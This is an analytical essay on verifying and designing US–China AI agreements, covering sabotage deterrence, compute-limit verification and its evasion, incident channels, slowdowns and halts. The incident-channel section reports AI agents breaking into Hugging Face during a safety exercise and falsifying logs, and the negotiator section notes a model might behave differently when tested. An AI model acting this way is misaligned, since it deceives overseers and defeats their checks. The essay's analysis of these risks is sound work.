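Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to stop each other from winning. They propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Rivals might steal or corrupt the project's software, cut off its chip supply, or attack its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such projects are vulnerable because large data centres are hard to hide or put underground, and most AI companies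 have poor security.

The threat of sabotage lowers the value of racing. In the simple model, a 5% risk of catastrophe isn't enough for a deal if each side gives itself a 60% chance of winning. Suppose sabotage stops the would-be winner with probability *z* and leaves both states with 0. A deal becomes possible if 1.2 × 0.95 × (1 − *z*) ≤ 0.98, so *z* must be at least about 14%. If sabotage were certain to succeed, neither state could realistically expect to win, and an equal division could pass the strict test.

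But as with Syria's chemical weapons, whether every party gains depends on whether the threat counts as part of the default. The leading state loses by accepting an equal division if the comparison is a race in which nobody threatens sabotage. Iskander Rehman and colleagues call such threats unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the coercion begins with the state seeking total dominance, and that sabotage is self-defence.

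Rehman and colleagues also doubt that the threat would deter anyone, because a state that gives in loses its AI project, about what it would lose in an attack, and so may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that continued would also have to pay to protect the project, and that its rivals could escalate further. They add that threats aimed at the riskiest methods could push a determined state towards safer ones.

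Sabotage also requires knowing when to act. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, threats to destroy a rogue data centre rest on the assumption that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time. David Abecassis argues that intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, and that states could set earlier limits if they had better information. Jason Ross Arnold warns that states cannot easily see a rival's progress and that sudden advances could surprise them. A state that misread the signs might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that this could lead to conflict, but they blame the race itself. They say that without some form of deterrence, a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer a preventive war.

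In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each does best by sabotaging the other. Repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes make the rivalry worse, though large enough shared risks could make cooperation possible. If mutual sabotage is the default, an agreement to end it could benefit both states. It would still fail the strict test if one state had a realistic chance of finishing its system despite the attacks.

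## Could limits on AI development be verified without giving away secrets?

An agreement to slow AI development, like a threat to sabotage it, works only if each side can tell what the other is doing. Most proposals would limit *compute*, the processing power that developers use to build a system. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips and often months. Training produces the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so the weights are one of a developer's most valuable secrets.

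*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspector's job into two parts. Inspectors must confirm that a state's declared uses of chips are real and allowed, and that it has no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A state can prove a great deal about a declared data centre by letting inspectors in, but it can't prove in the same way that it has no others. Iraq faced a similar difficulty over its weapons in the 1990s.

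### What an inspector could observe

Each kind of evidence answers a different question and exposes different secrets.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it misses | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip production and location** | How many new chips a state has and where they are | What the chips are doing, and chips made before tracking began | The size and sites of the state's computing capacity |
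| **Data-centre power** | That a large group of chips is running | Whether the chips are training a model | How heavily the state uses each site |
| **Records of training runs** | That a declared run happened as described | Runs that nobody declared | Training methods, data and possibly the weights |
| **Model evaluations** | How a model performs on particular tests | Abilities the tests don't bring out, and models nobody submits | The model's strengths and weaknesses |
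| **Staff reports** | Violations that staff know about and disclose | Violations by a small, loyal team | Anything else the staff know |

Chip production is the easiest of these to watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips at the factory and follow them to a data centre. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if governments let them in.

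Chips could also report their own location. A server at a known place would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 2 milliseconds would mean the chip was at most 300 kilometres away. Inspectors would learn roughly where it was and little else. But a state that extracted the chip's secret key could make another device reply in its place.

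Existing chips are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the data centres for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites and used mostly public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think a fuller search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

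Power use alone can't show that a site is training AI, because climate simulations and other scientific computing also draw a lot of power. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software in cooperative data centres identified AI training with 95% accuracy when it could also measure network traffic and chip activity. Nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) studies this problem on a small scale, using measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 chip, including some taken while the experimenter hid training inside a declared job of answering users' requests.

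Inspectors can check a training record by rerunning parts of the training. The developer saves copies of the weights at regular intervals and notes which data it used in between. The inspectors start from one saved copy, repeat the next stretch of training, and see whether they reach the next copy. If 1% of the stretches were false, rerunning 300 at random would give about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the inspectors would need the data, the code and the weights, which are what the developer most wants to protect.

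Evaluations have a similar problem. Inspectors have to know that the model they are testing is the one the state uses, so they need a way to compare the two sets of weights. Scher and Thiergart add that the science of evaluation is still at an early stage, so inspectors may learn little about whether a model is dangerous, even from an honest test.

Reports from staff can reveal violations without any new technology. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, interviews and ordinary espionage, but say that how well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Even a programme with as many workers as the Soviet biological weapons programme may not produce a leak that convinces everyone.

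Ansari rates 20 hardware-based methods by how ready they are for use. Governments could already inspect sites, meter power, control chip exports and collect records from companies that rent out computing power. The methods a treaty most needs still require research. These include chips that count their own operations, cryptographic proof of training, and built-in off-switches. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such chips, and that the chips would take another 4 years to become widespread.

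Baker and colleagues think states could probably evade the technical methods until research has advanced much further. Scher and Thiergart argue that closer physical access can often replace missing technology. Such access makes verification more feasible but worsens the trade-off between transparency and security. The methods that exist today expose the most, so a government that wanted an agreement soon would have to accept more openness than one that could wait for methods that expose less.

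### Stricter limits are harder to check

The limit determines how small a violation inspectors must be able to find. The H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose training uses 40% of that capacity. The last column is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of what outsiders could detect.

| Limit on one training run (operations) | H100s needed to exceed it in a month | Could outsiders find the site? |
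|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | About 1,000 | Probably not |
| 10²⁵ | About 10,000 | Usually, unless the state hides it |
| 10²⁶ | About 100,000 | Very probably, though a state might manage to hide it |
| 10²⁷ | About 1 million | Almost certainly, since it would need about as many chips as are unaccounted for worldwide |

Published proposals cover this whole range. A state could also exceed the second limit by using fewer chips for longer, such as 1,000 chips for ten months.

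Satellite images reveal data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers or chillers, which are unusual beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. A hundred fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In the one analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

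A low limit is the safest if the models are dangerous, but it is the hardest to verify, just as a complete nuclear ban is harder to verify than a cap.

### Why Vaynman and Volpe expect AI agreements to fail

Under Coe and Vaynman's two limits, inspection must detect enough to deter cheating without exposing more than a state could bear. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain how a technology's civilian uses affect both limits. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert one use to the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, an inspector who looks closely at one thing learns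 about many others.

Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 military technologies and found that agreements were most feasible for those that had few uses and were easy to distinguish from civilian technology, such as long-range missiles from about 1970. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 missile limits possible, but Vaynman and Volpe point to a change in Soviet rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. By the early 1970s it kept missiles in hardened silos and launched larger space rockets from well-known centres, so American analysts could tell the two apart without inspectors.

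Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But the technology has few other uses, so inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, and states have accepted intrusive inspections of such plants.

Vaynman and Volpe call the worst combination, low distinguishability and high integration, the "dead zone". It includes cyber weapons, drones and modern space technology. The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons, and failed each time. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, so each side wanted to inspect the other's spacecraft closely, but American officials feared that this would expose other military and commercial systems. Hostility between the two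 governments can't fully explain the failures, because in 1987 they accepted intrusive inspections of missiles under the INF Treaty.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too. They expect military and civilian AI to differ mainly in code that outsiders can't see, and armies and economies to use AI for almost everything. They call the obstacles to controlling it insurmountable, and suggest that states limit what they do with AI instead of what they build. States would then learn of a violation only after it had done harm, which may be tolerable for a cyberattack but not for the loss of control over a superintelligence.

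However, their prediction goes beyond their data, which cover weapons and the platforms that carry them but not components and supporting technologies such as microprocessors. Their prediction is also about agreements on military AI, whereas a limit on large training runs would apply whatever a run's purpose. Inspectors would have to tell large runs from small ones and training from other work, but they would not have to tell military models from civilian ones, which is harder. But states would also have to give up civilian models above the limit, so they would lose more by agreeing.

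Such a limit does not address integration. The same data centre may serve hospitals, banks and an intelligence agency, so an inspector who examined its work could learn about all of them. AI would leave the dead zone only if inspectors could measure how much training a site did without seeing anything else.

A state that hoped to dominate the others by cheating would also be hard to deter. The time training takes helps somewhat, because it gives rivals a chance to notice. If a secret run takes six months and a rival has a 20% chance of noticing it each month, the chance of catching it before it ends is about 74%. If the run takes two months, the chance is 36%.

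### What would make cheating easier

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. Every tenfold fall in the compute needed moves a dangerous training run up one row in the table of limits, from a site that satellites can see towards one that they can't. A tenfold fall takes 3.3 years if the compute needed halves every year, 2.1 years if it falls to a third each year, and one year if it falls to a tenth. Even the slowest of these illustrative rates leaves little time, because chips that count their own operations might take five and a half to eight years to become widespread. By then, halving every year would have cut the compute needed by a factor of 45 to 256.

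States could lower the limit as algorithms improved, but inspectors would then have to find smaller and smaller sites. States could also restrict the research itself, as Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors couldn't detect a research idea by looking for special chips or heat, so they would have to rely on interviews and informants, and would learn much more about what a rival's scientists were doing.

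A state could also use distributed training to divide a forbidden run among many permitted sites. Ansari cites a calculation that someone could hide the training of BLOOM, a language model from 2022, as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across several continents over ordinary internet connections. One project needed to synchronise its computers only once every 38 minutes, which leaves little traffic for inspectors to notice. It is unclear whether these methods can produce the most capable models. If they can, looking for large buildings won't be enough, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than data centres.

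A state may not need a large training run, because adapting an existing model usually takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it. A state that steals a rival's weights, or downloads weights that a company has published, can build on them and stay well under most limits. A state can also secretly train a large model, use it to teach a smaller one, and declare only the smaller one. Nobody can recall weights after they have spread. A limit on training is much less useful once dangerous weights have leaked, so securing the weights is part of verification.

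These developments would be most useful to a government with a secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only when the agreement begins. But a state that meant to cheat would stockpile chips before signing, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Those chips would eventually wear out, but better algorithms could make them more dangerous before then.

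### Showing compliance and nothing else

A neutral inspector would report only whether each side was complying. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear technology to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's methods one by one for lessons about AI.

In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the IAEA's inspectors for industrial espionage. The risk was bearable because the inspectors would see only the nuclear industry. An AI inspector who turned out to be a spy, like the CIA's people in Iraq, could do even more damage by copying a model's weights and taking them home, which is impossible with an enrichment plant. The safest neutral inspector is therefore one who never sees the weights.

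Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, says that new tools could make AI governance credible without requiring states or firms to expose their secrets. In one of several methods with this aim, the developer gives inspectors a *hash* of each saved copy of the weights. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if the file changes, and it can't be used to reconstruct the file, so the developer commits to a record without showing it. Later, both sides rerun randomly chosen parts of the record on a small group of computers that they have jointly secured, and only the result leaves those computers. Building computers that both Washington and Beijing trust would be hard, and neither side has yet had to try.

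Reruns check only declared work. To rule out undeclared work, the data centre must also show that its declared jobs used nearly all of its chips' time. If a site with 10,000 chips accounts for 95% of their time, the equivalent of 500 chips is unexplained. Across a hundred such sites, that adds up to 50,000 chips, enough for a serious violation if distributed training works well.

Another approach records the data passing into and out of a group of chips. The inspectors' recording device might be used to spy, so *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data without a processor that both sides have to trust. The method provides raw evidence of what the chips did, but inspectors would still need other tools to judge whether that was allowed.

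Inspectors can learn even less if the chips are limited in what they can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The outside connection could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange in ordinary large-scale training. Inspectors would check the cables without looking at the code. This approach may not last, because training methods that need less communication would weaken it.

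Switching the chips off is the most private method. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a complete shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't be sure what a site is doing. An inspector can confirm that a building has no power without learning anything about the models its owner has trained. So a complete halt is easier to verify at declared sites than a partial limit, but states would lose every benefit the chips provide.

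Several of these methods depend on hardware that the inspected state holds and might try to alter. Ansari argues that such hardware must show signs of tampering that inspectors can later find, as IAEA seals do, but needn't be impossible to break into. A government with a specialised laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands one at a time would be impractical. It could do more by planting a flaw in every chip during design or manufacture. China would have particular reason to worry about such a flaw if the chips came from American designers, and about giving another country the power to switch them off.

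Joint design might ease that fear. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) concludes that research on verification is one of the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals, but warns that a partner could plant weaknesses in whatever the two sides build together. It also describes a precedent, the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed observation flights and let the observed country inspect the visiting aircraft's sensors or supply the aircraft itself. Similarly, the inspected side could build the monitoring devices, and the inspecting side could take apart a random sample of them.

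Privacy also matters for the strict test because inspectors keep what they learn even if the agreement collapses. If they copied a model, its owner could not make it secret again. Under an agreement that revealed only whether each side was complying, each could resume the race from where it stood.

### Is compute easier to monitor than other weapons?

Scher and colleagues think that limits on AI are practical to verify because advanced chips are expensive and specialised, and developers need thousands of them. Few companies can make these chips. A large data centre uses a lot of power and is visible from space. A laboratory that grows anthrax, by contrast, can look like any other laboratory. Chips also have to run for a long time before they produce anything dangerous, so inspectors have months to notice a violation.

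Ansari takes seriously the opposing view that AI compute is simply distributed computing, and that governing it would require control over computers everywhere. Chips are much smaller than battleships and have many legitimate business uses. Better software can also make an old chip more dangerous, while a battleship stays as powerful as when it was built. Scher and colleagues accept that their proposal risks leaking sensitive information.

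Today, inspectors could probably monitor the largest training runs more easily than biological or cyber weapons, but less easily than battleships or missile silos. They would have much more trouble with runs that need only a few thousand chips. For the largest runs, secrecy is currently a more serious problem than monitoring, because the tools that would protect secrets are mostly untested.

A realistic trial would help settle the dispute. One team would try to hide a forbidden training run in a working data centre with thousands of chips, while a second tried to find it and a third tried to steal secrets through the monitoring equipment. If the second team caught most violations and the third learned almost nothing, AI would be outside the dead zone, at least for declared sites. Whether limits could be verified at hidden sites depends on whether governments can account for the chips that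 factories have made. If training on small, scattered groups of chips begins to produce models as capable as the best from large data centres, the sceptics will have been right that compute limits can't last long.

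## Which AI agreements would come closest to the strict test?

An AI agreement comes closest to meeting the strict test when it prevents accidents that neither side wants and changes nothing else about the race. The table gives verdicts on five kinds of agreement between the United States and China. Most of these agreements are only proposals, so the verdicts could change with the details.

| Agreement | Ordinary test | Shared-belief test | Strict test | Who could do worse than without it |
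|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incident channel** | Pass | Pass | Close | A state that reports an accident its rival would have missed |
| **Human control of nuclear launch** | Pass | Pass | Close | A state whose leaders might die before they could retaliate |
| **Matched slowdown** | Pass if both fear a race enough | Pass | Close, if delay is cheap | The state that would have won safely and sooner |
| **Halt** | Pass only if both greatly fear catastrophe | Pass | Fail | The state that would have won safely |
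| **Fixed shares of the benefits** | Depends on the shares | Pass if the total is large enough | Usually fail | The state that would have won safely |

### Warning each other about accidents

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out chip export controls, as Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Within a week, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House did not say which incidents would justify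 a message or what each side would share, the Greek site InfoCom reported in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the planned channel to be used when, for example, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breaks into websites in either country. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

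Suppose an American company's agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese network. If the United States reports it, it loses 1 through embarrassment and exposed secrets. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance that China finds the intrusion, takes it for an attack and retaliates, and the United States loses 20. That is an average loss of 2, so the United States gains 1 on average by reporting. But nine times out of ten China would not have retaliated, and reporting leaves the United States worse off by 1.

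A duty to report every accident would therefore fail the strict test. If each side could choose when to use the channel, a government that expected to lose by reporting could stay silent. The receiving side could still lose if it believed a false message, such as a claim that a deliberate attack was an accident. Technical records could support an honest message, but they might also reveal how the system worked. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

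Governments also can't report what companies don't tell them. Triolo says each government would first need to require its major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that the next round of talks was due on 27 November. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the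 September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.

### Which safety research could rivals share?

In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons but don't make the weapons more powerful or accurate. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries benefited from preventing accidental escalation, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

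Safety is harder to separate from capability in AI. Developers often train models by having people rate their answers, which makes the models both safer and more useful. If China's military had an AI system too unreliable to deploy, and the United States shared a better method for making AI follow instructions, the method could prevent accidents but also give China a working weapon. The United States might then be worse off than if it had kept the method to itself.

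| Research | How sharing could help a rival | Could rivals share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for verifying limits | A partner could plant weaknesses in them | Yes, if each side can examine them |
| Common safety procedures | Little, if they contain no technical secrets | Yes |
| Tests for help with making weapons | They may reveal what the tester knows about weapons | General methods only |
| Training models to follow instructions | It can make military systems more useful | Only what is already public |

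Bucknall and colleagues find the first two most suitable for cooperation. They also suggest that rivals could share techniques for preventing AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, provided the techniques reveal nothing sensitive. Such techniques resemble the nuclear locks because they prevent a danger to both countries without making the system a better weapon.

Much sharing already happens without an agreement. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country. Exchanging published work is close to safe because the rival could have read it anyway.

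### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, they also agreed to avoid integrating AI into nuclear command and control. A government that thinks automated launch is a bad idea whatever its rival does gives up nothing by promising not to use it. The promise can still help by making the rival less likely to keep its forces on high alert.

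But a government might want automated retaliation if it feared that a surprise attack would kill its leaders. That option could matter more to a country with fewer weapons to retaliate with, so the promise may be less safe for China than for the United States. Neither government can easily verify the other's compliance, since a computer that recommends a launch may look the same from outside as one that orders it. The promise is credible mainly because each government has its own reasons to keep people in charge.

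Bessent says that Trump and Xi made a broader promise in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, agreeing that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the promise does not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much a person must be involved.

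This broader promise is further from passing the strict test. In a conventional battle, the side that decides faster may win, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI for that reason. A state that would have won through automation would lose that advantage by keeping the promise. Liao also warns that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could rely on a machine's recommendations. If the promise required only that a person approve each recommendation, it might change little.

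### Slowing down together

Under a matched slowdown, both countries would take the same steps to make a race less dangerous, such as testing each model for longer before building the next. Like the safety check in the earlier race example, the slowdown could pass the strict test only if it did not change who won.

But delay makes winning less valuable. If winning is worth 100 and loses 2 for each year of delay, a six-month slowdown reduces it to 99. When the race would have ended safely anyway, the winner is worse off for slowing down, unless it gains at least 1 from not having to rush. The ordinary test is much easier to pass. If catastrophe is worth 0, lowering its probability by one percentage point is enough to make up for the delay.

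A common objection is that a slowdown favours the follower. Bessent argues that American companies need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint pause would prevent this only if the follower couldn't use the time to copy the leader or build more chip factories. If the follower closed the gap by a quarter of a month for every month of the pause, a six-month lead would shrink to four and a half months after half a year and disappear after two years.

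In principle, the two sides could avoid this by slowing everything equally. If research, chip production and spying all went at half speed, the race would take the same course over twice the time. No treaty could slow spying so precisely, so a real slowdown could preserve the order of finish only roughly. Freezing the present gap would be simpler, but it would deny China the chance to overtake, and McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

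The two sides could make their promises more credible by slowing down in short, renewable steps, as in Deng and Conitzer's model of gradual disarmament. If the United States paused its largest training runs for a month and then discovered that China had not, it would lose about a month of its lead. That loss would be bearable if the United States were six months ahead, but serious if it were only a few weeks ahead. Keeping the loss to a month also depends on detecting the violation quickly, which is easiest for the largest runs.

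### Halting development

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while letting people use existing AI. The United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council, which other countries could later join. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the higher limit allows.

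Whether governments would expect to gain from a halt depends on how much they fear catastrophe. Suppose that, for each country, winning is worth 1, a halt 0.3 and losing 0. A government that gives itself a 60% chance of winning a race without a catastrophe would prefer the halt only if it put the risk of catastrophe at the following levels.

| Payoff from catastrophe, where winning is worth 1 | Risk at which the halt becomes better |
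|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 | 19% |
| −10 | 3% |

The halt passes the shared-belief test because both countries would gain if they agreed that the risk was high enough. It fails the strict test if either country had a realistic chance of winning safely, so it would come much closer to passing if governments came to share Scher and colleagues' view that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. A country could still do worse under the halt if progress would have stalled by itself before becoming dangerous, because the treaty would have needlessly restricted useful research and imposed costs on industry.

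Secret projects are a greater threat to a halt than to a slowdown. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a hidden site with 100,000 H100 chips. In a month, such a site could complete a training run 100 times larger than the halt allows. If a slowdown permitted runs of 10²⁶ operations, the same site could only match what every signatory was doing openly. An honest signatory of the halt might therefore fall further behind a cheater than it would have in an open race.

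Scher and colleagues would have the coalition search for hidden projects and disrupt them if necessary. Signatories could also keep chips and researchers ready to resume work. This would limit how long a cheater stayed ahead, but it would also make it easier for any signatory to break out of the treaty.

### Paying the country that would have won

Sharing the benefits could compensate the leader for giving up the race, but nobody knows for certain who would have won. Say the winner would get 1 without an agreement and the loser 0.2. If either could realistically have won, a treaty with fixed shares must give each of them at least 1 to pass the strict test. Cooperation would then have to produce a total of at least 2, compared with 1.2 from a safe race.

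The shares could instead depend on who was ahead on an agreed date. A total of 1.2 would then be enough if the country ahead on that date was the one that would have won. But both countries would hurry to be ahead by then, so the treaty would bring back the race it was supposed to prevent.

Fixed shares would work better if superintelligence produced so much wealth that half of it was worth nearly as much to a government as all of it. A new medicine also works just as well when a rival's citizens can take it too. Military dominance can't be shared, so a government that mainly wants dominance will not accept wealth instead.

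Both sides also need to trust that the payment will arrive. A country that controlled superintelligence could refuse to share its benefits, and other countries might be unable to force it to. Payments would therefore have to begin early and continue in instalments. Chips are an obvious form of payment to China, but they could also help its military, and the United States still won't license sales of chips more advanced than Nvidia's H200. Tariff cuts would carry less risk. The two governments have proposed them on about $30 billion of each other's goods, though cuts on that scale would be little compensation for losing a race to superintelligence.

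### Promises between companies

AI companies play a separate game, competing for customers, investors and staff. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for a slowdown and proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

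A company that admits evaluators without waiting for its rivals probably expects to gain whatever those rivals do, perhaps because customers and regulators will trust it more. Its secrets could leak, but evaluators who don't work for a rival pose less danger than a military adversary's inspectors. Coordinated pacing is harder because a company that slows down alone falls behind.

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force.

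This lets a company ignore the accord safely and puts any company that plans to keep it at risk. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a company that keeps its promise while its rival breaks its own gets 1, instead of the 2 it would have had without an agreement. The accord would therefore pass the strict test only if something other than the law made companies comply. An auditor that published its findings could help, as could large customers who refused to buy from violators.

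All six signatories are American, so under stricter controls they could also lose ground to Chinese companies. Even so, some of their executives seem to want a change of course. VOA reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to preserve human autonomy.

### AI systems as negotiators

Governments can't prove how they would have responded to a different offer, but AI negotiators might be able to. DiGiovanni suggests that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments by sending other AI agents to act for them under instructions that outsiders can audit.

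For example, the United States and China could each give an AI negotiator its demands and a less damaging fallback to use if the talks fail. Each would then let the other test a copy of its negotiator on a secure computer. China could run the American negotiator through thousands of simulated talks, accepting the fallback in some and refusing it in others. If the American demands stayed the same, China would have evidence of participation independence. Both governments would then have to let their negotiators make binding commitments for them.

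A surrogate goal might make some of this testing unnecessary. DiGiovanni asks whether a rival could verify that the negotiator had the new goal instead of checking its response to every possible offer. He also suggests a partial solution for making the new target attractive enough. The negotiator could give in to a threat against the surrogate goal that would lower the threatener's payoff by 10 if carried out as readily as to an ordinary threat that would lower it by 11. The threatener would then have a reason to choose the harmless target even if it slightly doubted the negotiator's sincerity.

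These ideas remain speculative because nobody can inspect a modern AI system well enough to be sure how it will behave. Scher and colleagues note that developers cannot be certain how a model will act in situations unlike its training. An AI negotiator might recognise that it was being tested and behave differently in the real talks. Tests could also reveal the worst terms a government would accept, as American codebreakers discovered the worst terms Japan would accept in 1921. A government that disliked the result could overrule its negotiator, unless it had already given up the power to do so.

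Developers could also accidentally prevent AI systems from using SPIs. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI system must never change its values without human approval. If a war had killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit further conflict. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans.

DiGiovanni's agenda includes plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, overlook SPIs when they would help, or misunderstand how they work. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between AI agents. The agenda's only evidence so far is informal experience that current models mostly reason poorly about SPIs, even with substantial background material, though they can help with some conceptual tasks. DiGiovanni thinks clear failures may appear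 in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases, and is unsure how much they would reveal about future systems.

### People outside the agreement

An SPI protects its parties but may harm others. Two companies that agreed to develop AI more slowly could both save money while their customers waited longer for better products. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by the United States and China alone would last only a couple of years before another developer caught up, so their proposal also calls for pressing other countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, imposing sanctions. A country that joined only to escape sanctions could end up worse off than if nobody had proposed a treaty.

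People within a signatory may also disagree with their government. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Days later Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Under the rule that settled whose judgement counted for Japan in 1922, Trump's would count, because he can commit the country. But a later government could judge the same agreement differently.

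One reply is to apply the tests to outsiders as well. An incident channel does well on them, since people in other countries would also suffer from a war that began by mistake. A halt would save lives if the race would otherwise have ended in catastrophe, but if it would have ended safely, some patients would die waiting for treatments that AI could have helped discover.

The strict test is almost impossible to pass if it covers everyone affected, because nearly any policy leaves somebody worse off in some realistic outcome. It is most useful when applied to a few parties who can each refuse to sign. For effects on the public, the size and likelihood of the gains and losses matter more than whether the agreement passes the test.
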